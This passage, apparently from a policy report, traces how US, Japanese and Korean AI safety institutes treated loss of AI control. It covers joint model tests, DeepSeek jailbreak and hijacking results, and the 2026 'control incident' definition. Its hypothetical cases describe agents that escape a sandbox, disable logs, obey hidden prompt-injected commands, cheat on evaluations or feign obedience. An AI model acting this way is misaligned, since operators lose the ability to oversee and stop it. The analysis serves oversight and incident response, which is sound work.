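The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) quotes the order's definition in full in a footnote, but its main text is about people who deliberately misuse models. Its list of dangers keeps the order's first two examples and adds the generation of child sexual abuse material and of non-consensual intimate images of real people. It replaces the order's third example, the evasion of human control, with the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation". The new wording omits "human control" and describes a model helping a person to deceive.

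The method in the guidance would have made it hard to include evasion of human control, even if the guidance had tried to. Developers start by writing threat profiles, each of which names a dangerous capability, a malicious actor who might use it and the task that actor might accomplish. They then estimate the harm, decide how much risk they will accept, and hold back a release if the risk exceeds that level. This format suits a criminal group that wants help with malware, but not a model that deceives its own developer, because there is no outside actor to name. The list of known risks that developers should consider for their profiles doesn't include even deception by people.

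The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from January 2025, dropped deception from the main list as well. It has new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on evading control. A footnote states that the guidance does not cover "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". Harm from a misaligned model would usually be accidental in this sense, since nobody intends it, so the footnote comes close to excluding it explicitly. Another footnote still contains the order's full definition. In its comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer statement of scope and gave bias and unlawful discrimination as examples of what was left out.

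The order called for guidelines on the safety, security and trustworthiness of these models in general, but the institute chose to begin with misuse, which involves an attacker. It might have written companion guidance on accidents later.

### Autonomy in the memorandum and the taskforce

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued on 24 October, made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The institute was to assess risks from cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", a new name for the risk of AI evading human control. The Department of Energy handled nuclear risk.

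The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. Two of the abilities it had to look for go beyond giving a person technical help: the ability to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and the ability to automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous capabilities.

Autonomy differs from evading control. An agent can work alone for a week and still stop when its operator tells it to, and a person may have started the malicious behaviour. But a system that can't act alone for long is unlikely to stay outside human control, so these tests would have measured a relevant ability.

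The memorandum gave autonomy less support than the other risks. It directed the institute to write guidance for developers, and the listed topics include measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities but not autonomy. It also provided for classified testing of cyber, nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks, but not of autonomy.

On 20 November the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the defence, energy and homeland security departments, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce would cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". Autonomy was not named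 and could only fall under "and more", although NIST described the taskforce as a way of carrying out the memorandum. This was probably because each of the named subjects already had an agency with experts and laboratories, and no agency had a comparable claim to AI systems that act on their own.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The American institute had access because both companies had signed agreements with it earlier that year, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported. The agreements were voluntary, and the order's reporting duties did not require companies to let the government run its own tests.

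For many of the tests, staff ran the model as an agent. They gave it a task and software tools, and the model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command. The testers' software ran the command in a sealed virtual environment and returned the result, and this repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first looked for problems on practice tasks and adjusted the prompts and tools, so that a poor set-up would not hide what the model could do.

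NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the first three. The table shows each main score next to the best comparison model's score from the same report.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
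|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps are very small. On the American hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The two reports are also hard to compare. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the machine-learning test in November, but in December, when it was one of the comparison models for o1, none of those models scored above 49%. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using software tools, so its scores may be too low.

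In biology, where only the US institute published results, Sonnet did worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice research questions. When given specialist software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. O1 performed about as well as the best comparison models and also improved with tools. In the safeguards tests, both institutes could routinely get Sonnet to answer requests it should have refused.

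Of the domains the institutes tested, software and AI development was the closest to autonomy. The AI Security Institute later counted hour-long software tasks and AI research tasks as "autonomy skills", and a model that can improve other models has part of the second ability in the memorandum. Hacking skill would also help a system to escape. But the institutes presented the hacking tests as tests for misuse, and the software tests as a measure of how far AI could make other software more capable. The safeguards tests examined whether users could get round a model's restrictions rather than whether a model could evade its overseers. Neither announcement reports whether a model tried to deceive anyone, copy itself or avoid being stopped.

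The tests therefore covered only part of the order's wording. They had domains for its first two examples, weapons and hacking, but not for the third, evasion of human control. They addressed evasion only through general skills that an evasive system would also need. The memorandum came too late to affect the Sonnet test, but the o1 report, which came almost two months after the memorandum, has no domain for autonomy either. The institute still had until April 2025 to meet the memorandum's deadline, so it may not have added one yet.

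American wording can't fully explain the gap, because the British institute had loss of control among its four founding priorities and its half of the published results has the same gap. Both institutes had short periods of access, and the American half relied heavily on public benchmarks for biology, hacking and machine learning. The institutes also warned against overinterpreting the results, which covered "a narrow set of domains" and were not a judgement on whether either model was safe to release.

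### What survived the revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reporting duties and the proposed rule lost their basis. The definition also lost its legal force, although it remained in the footnotes of the draft guidance, on which NIST (2025) kept accepting comments until 15 March.

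The institute outlasted the order because the order had not created it, and it kept its name until it was refocused in June 2025. The testing agreements also continued, and OpenAI has since described joint work with the US and British institutes on biological safeguards and product security. NIST lists another joint exercise with the British institute in 2026. By May of that year, the TRAINS taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

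Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 restored some of the earlier order's tasks but did not compel developers to take part. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the National Security Agency now decides which systems count as "covered frontier" models, and developers choose whether to submit them for testing.

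## The US institute since June 2025, from demonstrable risks to control incidents

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The mission he gave it doesn't mention loss of control. That mission had barely changed by October 2026, when the institute, renamed again, helped write federal guidance on what companies should do when AI agents get around the controls on them.

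### The mission Lutnick announced

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes the centre the main federal contact for AI companies and lists six tasks:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten the country, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
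- assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves;
- develop test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
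- represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Biden's national security memorandum had already made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing and required it to assess the same three risks, along with "system autonomy". Lutnick's list omits autonomy without explanation. Staff could still study it if they could show that the risk was demonstrable, but they no longer had instructions to do so.

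The task about backdoors comes closest to loss of control, because staff must also look for "other covert, malicious behavior", which would include a model that secretly works against its user. But the task applies only to adversaries' systems. A Chinese model that quietly sabotaged its users' code would clearly fall within the mission, whereas an American model that did the same because its training had gone wrong would fit only loosely, under the general task of improving security.

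Resisting foreign regulation was also a new job, and an odd one for a technical body. The statement doesn't name any government, but the EU is an obvious candidate because of its AI Act. The European AI Office belongs to the same international network as the American institute.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov, in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), described the old institute as a body for understanding AI's inherent risks and advising on how to reduce them, and expected the new one to focus more on the potential of commercial systems. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from safety to secure innovation and found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", since he promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to free innovators from them. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*,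 published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that the old institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. The text supports MacKenzie's view on testing for weapons and hacking, but not on autonomy.

### The case for demonstrable risks

Lutnick argued that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This doesn't describe the institute very well, because it had never regulated anyone. Companies gave it access by agreement and were free to ignore its guidance on misuse. The one binding duty on companies, to report large training runs, had lapsed with Biden's executive order in January.

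The department could have made a better argument from its own claims that advances in AI would strengthen both the economy and national security, and that its contribution was scientific and industrial expertise. If those claims are right, an institute that holds up American companies over a risk it can't measure weakens the security it is supposed to protect. It should therefore focus on risks it can test. In a hacking exercise, the target is either broken into or not, and a chemist can judge whether a model's instructions would produce a weapon. In mid-2025 nobody had a comparable test for whether people would lose control of a model. There was also little evidence that they might. Even several months later, the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. And because companies take part voluntarily, an institute that publishes speculative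 warnings about their products could lose access to those products.

The "demonstrable" standard is hard to apply consistently. For biological and chemical weapons, it must refer to a capability, since nobody was proposing to wait for an attack. But on that reading self-replication was demonstrable too, because the British institute already had a benchmark for it, RepliBench. Requiring that loss of control has already happened would be a much stricter standard than the one for weapons. The "demonstrable" standard is also somewhat circular, because somebody has to research a risk before it can be demonstrated.

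The White House did ask for some of that research. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, and robustness is the ability to keep working properly under attack. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), written by the law firm Arnold & Porter for its clients, says that the administration would back research in all these areas. According to the encyclopaedia article *AI Action Plan*, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead a technology programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan also calls for the subject to have priority in the next national strategy for AI research.

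The administration left loss of control out of its institute's mission, but it also proposed paying for research on controlling AI. "Control" in the plan may mean only getting a system to do reliably what a soldier or an engineer asks of it, whereas the British Control team's safeguards are meant to hold against a misaligned model. The two overlap a good deal. For example, a tool that shows why a model ignored an instruction would be useful whether the cause was a fault or misalignment.

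### What the institute tested and published

The institute's best-known work under its new name is a set of assessments of Chinese models. In the first major one, in autumn 2025, staff ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged behind the American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to the trade publication GovConExec, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and the gap was mainly in software engineering and hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini matched the best DeepSeek model's results at 35% lower cost.

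Two of the findings concern what happens when somebody attacks a model or tries to misuse it:

- **Hijacking.** Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that pulled it away from the user's task. In the test environments, hijacked agents often sent phishing emails or passed on login details, GovConExec adds.
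- **Jailbreaking.** This means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. DeepSeek's models answered 94% of such requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The figure of 12 times is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If an American model follows 1% of malicious instructions, the DeepSeek model follows 12%, but if the American model follows 5%, the DeepSeek model follows 60%. The jailbreaking figures are easier to interpret because they are given as rates.

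The evaluation also covered subjects unrelated to control. On a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers that echoed the Chinese Communist Party. The institute also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Both subjects are part of the institute's mission, which includes foreign influence and the adoption of foreign AI.

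The institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and then two models from Z.ai, another Chinese company. NIST described the safeguards of the first, GLM-5.2, as mixed. They allowed the model to help develop software exploits as an agent, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards. But the model seemed harder to hijack than the other openly available Chinese models the institute had tested. The staff added that the safeguards matter less because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove them. The developer also can't withdraw a model or shut it down once thousands of people have copies, though the institute did not present this as a question of control.

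NIST calls agent hijacking a key area of focus for the institute, which began working on it before changing its name. In these attacks, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the emails, websites or code that an agent reads, hoping the agent will obey them. For example, when someone asks an agent to summarise their inbox, one message might contain white text on a white background telling the agent to forward every invoice to another address. Hijacking is technically close to loss of control, since in both cases an agent stops following its operator, but it is a form of misuse because another person temporarily gains control of the agent.

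Cheating in tests comes much closer to loss of control. The institute has published a post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", which NIST features on the institute's home page. A model cheats when it gets a high score in a way the testers did not intend, for instance by finding the answers online. For a testing body this is primarily a measurement problem, because a score obtained by cheating doesn't show what the model can do. But the AI system is also breaking the rules of its task without being told to. The British institute had encountered the same problem in its own tests.

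The rest of the institute's output is mostly about measurement and security. NIST lists a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models, a review of the difficulties of monitoring AI after deployment, and an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. The institute is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift (how much a model improves what a person can do), which is a question about misuse. Monitoring after deployment is more relevant to loss of control, since people can't correct a system if they don't know what it is doing.

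The institute also conducted another joint exercise with its British counterpart in mid-2026, after their official priorities had diverged considerably. The different wording of their mandates evidently did not stop them from sharing technical work.

### The June 2026 order and the change to "super intelligence"

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave intelligence officials a larger role in testing by having the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models the voluntary scheme covers. Unclassified evaluations remain part of the institute's mission. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), in a summary that relies on secondary reporting, describes the order as mainly about cyber defence. The summary lists both the voluntary framework and a directive for agencies to buy and deploy defensive AI tools faster.

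This division affects which risks get attention. The NSA specializes in signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so it will probably judge models largely by how well they can hack. That would catch many systems that might escape human control, because hacking is one way to escape. It might miss a model with modest hacking skills and a strong tendency to ignore instructions.

In the autumn, after Trump's order of 29 September on "the Era of Super Intelligence", the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's new mission page has the same six tasks as the 2025 text, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" throughout. The sentence about demonstrable risks is intact, with the same three examples.

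Philosophers and AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" (SI) for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, as does the British Alignment team. In official American documents, the term now means roughly what "AI" meant before. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on "AI Incident Management", and in November it published a report on the workshop titled "NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management". An "SI control incident" therefore need not involve a system more capable than people.

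### From AI incidents to control incidents

The Action Plan's clause on incident response turned out to matter more for loss of control than its clause on control research. It directed NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to prepare standards and response teams for failures of AI systems. The May workshop was part of this work. *AI Incident Management*, the workshop slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), proposes two categories of incident. The first is an attack on an AI system, such as stealing the model or poisoning its training data. The second is harm caused by the use or malfunction of an AI system.

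An agent that broke out of a test environment by itself would have been hard to place in this scheme. It would have counted as a malfunction only if it caused harm, and it would have been grouped with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and flattery that feeds users' delusions. The same list included "reward hacking", or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked, so the scheme did cover some uninstructed behaviour, but not as a separate category.

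On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, linked the guidance to statements that summer by several leading AI companies that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

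The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The compromised measures must set the limits of the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. They can be explicit or implicit, so an action can count even if no written rule forbade it. The event may happen in development, testing or use, whether or not it affects anyone outside the organisation.

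A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Near-misses can reveal a weak safeguard before an agent gets past it.

An action is "uninstructed" here if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies count an action as instructed if the agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page, or if the action comes from a backdoor that somebody deliberately built into the model. Neither case is a control incident, although the agent may behave exactly as it would in one.

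The exclusion makes sense because the two kinds of event need different remedies. After a prompt injection, investigators look for the attacker and how they got in, and organisations already have cybersecurity guidance for that. When there is no attacker, the cause lies in the agent's training, the operator's description of the task, or a gap in the controls. Other copies of the model might then do the same thing in similar circumstances.

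The exclusion also shows how far the institute had moved from its 2025 mission. Agent hijacking was one of its main research subjects, and backdoors in adversaries' models were the part of its mission closest to a model turning on its user. Neither is a control incident under the October definition, which covers only an AI system acting against its operator's limits without a person causing it to, a subject Lutnick's text had left out.

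CAISI could write this under its existing mission. Its first task was already to develop guidelines for improving the security of AI systems, and a sandbox breach is a security problem whether a person or an AI system causes it. The events also counted as "demonstrable" risks, because companies themselves had reported them.

### How it differs from a cybersecurity incident

American law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers information or an information system, or that breaks or threatens to break security rules. The NIST, NSA and CISA document distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source.

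If an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to, the break-in is both a cybersecurity incident for that company and a control incident for the agent's operator. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' other examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes payments that nobody approved.

Suppose a company is testing an agent overnight by having it speed up a slow program in a closed environment with access to one library of approved software. The agent finds a badly configured gateway, uses it to reach the open internet and downloads somebody else's solution. It also turns off the logging program, which was slowing the machine down. An engineer notices in the morning and stops the run, and nobody outside the company is harmed.

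This is a control incident. The agent's actions were significant, and neither the engineer nor an attacker had directed it to take them. The agent compromised both the limit on network access, which defined the scope of the task, and the logs, which were there for human oversight. It may have turned off the logs only to save time, but the definition doesn't require deception, hostility or a hidden goal, so the engineer can classify the event without settling the agent's intent.

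Small changes to the case give different results:

| What happens instead | Control incident? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries the gateway, but it holds | No, a near-miss | The agent compromised nothing, but it could have |
| A document in the library contains a hidden command to open the gateway, and the agent obeys | No | An adversary gave the instruction |
| The engineer asks the agent to look for ways out | No | The operator gave the instruction |
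| The agent stays within its limits and produces a program that doesn't work | No | It failed at the task but broke no controls |
| A hidden command makes the agent open the gateway, and the agent then turns off the logs by itself | Probably, for the logs | Nobody directed that action |

The last case is the hardest because the definition doesn't fully settle it. According to a footnote, an action that results from a prompt injection is not "the primary cause" of a control incident, which suggests that something else could be. To decide, the engineer would have to know which of the agent's actions followed from the command, but the agent has turned off the logs that would normally show this. The British institute's finding that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do makes such questions even harder to answer.

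Four days later, the NSA's own announcement described control incidents slightly differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA 2026). That wording might exclude the overnight test, which had little effect on the world, and include an agent that misunderstood a request and deleted a customer's files, even if it broke no controls. The joint document is the better guide because all three agencies wrote it and it contains the formal definition. But the discrepancy suggests that people inside the government were not yet using the term in quite the same way.

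### Control incidents and older ideas of loss of control

A control incident is much less serious than loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, in which people have no clear path to regaining control. In the overnight test, the engineer regained control by stopping the run. The UN panel's definition is broader and covers any case in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, so the few hours before morning might count. The American threshold is lower than either, because an agent meets it by breaking one significant control, even if a person could have stopped it at any moment.

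The low threshold lets a government count control incidents and learn from them without waiting for a loss of control in the strict sense, which it hopes will never happen. Aviation regulators similarly record runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on a runway where it shouldn't be, whether or not there is a collision, and use the figures to find airports that need attention. A rise in control incidents could be a similar warning. It could also mean only that companies were running more agents or watching them more closely, so the number would need to be compared with the amount of agent activity.

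The term covers only active loss of control. It excludes passive loss of control, such as when caseworkers in a benefits office stop reading an AI system's decisions, because the operators have stopped using their controls without the system compromising them. The definition also excludes cases where a person deliberately tells a capable system to resist all interference, because the system would then be following instructions. Such a case would be one of the most dangerous, and under the American scheme it would be a matter for criminal investigators or the cybersecurity services.

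The new wording is clearer than the phrase about evading human control in Biden's 2023 order because it specifies that the agent, not a person, gets around the controls. The new term also applies to events, whereas the order's phrase described a capability that nobody quite knew how to test for. Unlike the order, however, which placed legal duties on some companies, the October guidance is not legally binding.

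### Reporting to the government

The guidance groups its ten practices into five stages that follow the usual cybersecurity pattern: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the practices are meant especially for models that are not yet released or that run with reduced safeguards. A company is likely to be testing such models when something goes wrong, and the public knows least about them.

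The report stage has three practices: coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Government notification is the ninth of the ten practices, all of which are voluntary. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, had distinguished incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body, from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The October practices allow for both incident reporting and this wider exchange.

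*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (March 2025) proposes a stricter version. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that its system doesn't threaten the country. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and demand information about the cause. This definition would include some events that are not control incidents, such as a laboratory result showing that a safeguard doesn't work. The regime would also need legislation, which the American agencies did not have.

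The agencies advise each company to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, the government would learn little from comparing companies' voluntary reports, even honest ones, because one company may report every blocked connection and another only break-ins.

Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing the incident. Johnson writes that the agencies warned companies against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and that they want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had told Congress earlier that month that companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. If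 he is right, following the advice would mean either hiring many more people or running fewer agents. The agencies also recommend independent auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson agree that companies need them, but object that the leading companies depend on a small group of little-known research organisations, including METR, instead of established security firms.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced the report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The bulletin lists the sources of harm as misuse, malfunction "or unintended actions", while the May slides listed only the first two. NIST plans more guidance, and its next steps include updating the general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, improving how companies collect evidence, and working out who is responsible for what when a model's developer, the business that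 deploys it and its user are different parties.

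## Loss of control in the Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes

Japan's AI Safety Institute uses "controllability" to mean how well a company can contain an AI system that has gone wrong, whatever the cause, which differs from the similar-sounding American idea of a control incident. South Korea's institute named loss of control as a risk when it opened, then said it would keep its test results private. In Singapore, the subject comes up mainly in a research agenda and in advice to businesses.

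### Japan's founding tasks

Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. According to the economy ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), its job was to examine "the evaluation methods for AI safety and other related matters". The director, Akiko Murakami, was a former IBM researcher who had become chief digital officer of an insurance company.

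*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), the Cabinet Office's founding paper for Japan's institute, gives it three provisional tasks: researching standards and guidance, working out how to carry out safety evaluations, and cooperating with institutes abroad. The first task includes disinformation, cybersecurity, checking tools and a test environment. The list doesn't mention control, although the ten government bodies involved include the defence ministry and the police. Japan AISI (2025) published an almost identical task list in English eleven months later.

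Japan left loss of control out of its own list, although its officials knew about the risk. In a background page on the British institute, they listed its four testing priorities and translated the fourth, loss of control, as 統御不可能性 ("uncontrollability"), which they explained in brackets as behaviour that people would never have expected. This is looser than the British definition, because unexpected behaviour is often harmless, and a system could also escape control in a way that everyone had predicted. The page on the American institute's consortium mentions autonomous replication as a capability to evaluate.

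### Observation and control in the evaluation guide

The institute's main publication is a guide for companies that develop or supply AI systems. It first appeared in September 2024, and a revision in July 2026 added a section on control. The institute's page for the guide offers the revision only in Japanese, and the English *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) does not include that section.

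Japan AISI's revised *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026) defines AI safety as six qualities: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The institute defines "human-centred" as respecting human rights and extending what people can do, and doesn't include human control in the definition. Earlier versions of the guide had ten perspectives from which to evaluate a system, ranging from harmful output to data quality. The revision adds 観測と制御 ("observation and control"), which applies only to AI agents.

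The staff added it because agents were spreading and the old list didn't cover what could go wrong with them. According to the institute's summary of the revision, they collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents and sorted them by the part of the system involved and by the harm. They concluded that preventive measures would not catch everything, since an agent's behaviour can depart from what its designers expected once it is running. A company should therefore have three kinds of safeguard, and the guide has sample questions for each:

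- **Prevention.** Does the agent have only the permissions it needs? If it operates machinery, is it unable to bypass the safety devices?
- **Observation.** Can the company detect an agent drifting away from its original goal over a long run, or raising its own privileges? Can it count how many agents are running?
- **Control.** If something abnormal happens during a high-risk task, can a person step in and stop the agent?

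This is fairly close to loss of control in the ordinary sense, because control here means being able to stop or correct a system. The institute also recommends recording an agent's chain of thought. It notes an argument that, for safety reasons, companies should not collect or store this text, and suggests as a compromise that they encrypt it and decrypt it only after something has gone wrong.

The appendix goes further than the questions. It includes the risks that an agent will get round filters, permissions and monitoring, or pretend to be obedient to avoid safety measures. It also states that hostile behaviour can come from an agent's own reasoning as well as from an attacker. These are all forms of active loss of control, but some are listed under unexpected headings. Misalignment comes under explainability, which implies that the main difficulty is understanding the system's decisions.

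The British and Japanese institutes differ most clearly in outlook on self-replication. The British institute tests whether a model could keep a copy of itself running beyond its operators' reach. The Japanese institute worries that agents will multiply until there are too many to manage, using up computing resources and setting off chain reactions. A company would address the Japanese concern by counting its agents and capping their resources, but those caps would not affect a copy running on someone else's servers.

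The guide covers passive loss of control better than the American definition of a control incident does. Its appendix lists cases where people lose the skills they would need to intervene, or rely on agents so much that their judgement weakens. Another entry, "saturation of monitoring capacity", describes agents producing so many alerts and requests for approval that the people responsible can't keep up. Staff in that position still have the means and permission to stop the agents, but they don't have time to work out when they should.

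The tests are narrower than the list of risks. One method is to check design documents against a checklist. The other is to run the agent in a realistic test environment, feed it attacks such as hidden instructions, and confirm that people can stop it. This second method shows whether the stop function works when somebody uses it. None of the sample questions covers whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, or whether it would try to deceive the person deciding whether to stop it.

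The company that builds or supplies the system would normally do the testing. The institute describes outside evaluation as a useful supplement that is still uncommon in Japan.

### Controllability as containment

In January 2026, six months before the revised guide, Japan AISI published the *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), a framework for responding when AI systems go wrong. It starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and builds on an American standard for cybersecurity incidents. Its two evaluation criteria are observability and controllability. Observability is how far people can follow a system's decisions, internal state and data in real time. Controllability, which the institute also calls containment, is how far they can limit the effects of the system's autonomous behaviour.

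The institute illustrates the framework with an imaginary manufacturer, Company C, whose AI agent plans production and sends out orders. One night the agent reads an external report containing a hidden command and follows it, starting an unauthorised shipment. The goods have left by the time staff notice. The developer says the model is normal, the supplier says the command was unexpected, and nobody can establish the cause.

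The two criteria give four possible situations. The names in the table are the institute's, and the last column applies them to the warehouse.

| Can people see what is happening? | Can they contain it? | Institute's name | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Unmanaged | Staff find out after the goods have gone |
| Yes | No | Limited control | An alarm sounds, but nobody can block the order |
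| No | Yes | Limited observation | Staff can't find the fault, so they shut everything down |
| Yes | Yes | Ideal | Staff block one order and the rest of the work continues |

In the third row, the institute treats having to shut down a whole system as a sign of poor controllability, because a well-designed system would let the company disconnect one data source or switch to another model. This makes sense for a business, since most faults don't justify closing a factory. Researchers who study loss of control, however, usually ask whether people could completely shut down a system at all if it worked against them.

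The warehouse case is an AI incident under the Japanese definition, which covers any unexpected behaviour that breaks ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk that an organisation or society will tolerate. It would not be a control incident under the American definition of October 2026, because an outsider gave the instruction. The Japanese definition works better in the first hour of a response, when the company needs to stop the shipment and can't yet know who or what caused it. The American one is better for learning whether agents are bypassing their controls on their own, since the Japanese category mixes those cases with attacks and ordinary faults.

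One recommendation in the institute's framework is a separate control interface that has higher privileges than the AI system and keeps working during an anomaly. This would help even against an agent that resisted, because an agent that had taken over its own software environment still could not reach the interface, provided the two were actually separate.

Another recommendation looks riskier. The institute expects AI systems to change too quickly for people to update the defences by hand, so it proposes a second AI that would work out what caused an incident and decide how much to contain. In the version of the warehouse story that ends well, this AI reads the agent's logs and a policy engine blocks the order. In a similar scenario about mislabelled training data, the response is over before any person gets involved. But the American agencies have since warned companies against relying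 only on AI to monitor AI, and the British institute has found models becoming harder to monitor. The second AI would also depend on logs that an agent might have switched off.

Japan may soon put legal duties on some AI developers. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) reported that a Cabinet Office working group presented an outline for revising the country's AI law on 18 November 2026. Suppliers of powerful AI, including foreign suppliers, would have to take safety measures and report to the government, but only those that failed to report or disobeyed an order would face penalties. The news report describes the covered systems as ones that people could misuse for cyber-attacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. Any system capable of escaping human control would probably be good enough at hacking to be covered, but the reason for covering it would be the risk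 of misuse.

### South Korea's three categories of risk

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as a follow-up to the AI summit it had held that May, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory, hosts the institute.

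Loss of control had a prominent place at the launch. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* lists three groups of risk:

- technical limitations, such as malfunctions, hallucinations and bias;
- loss of control, with autonomous replication, AI weapon systems and superintelligence as examples;
- human misuse, such as harmful information, hacking and deepfakes.

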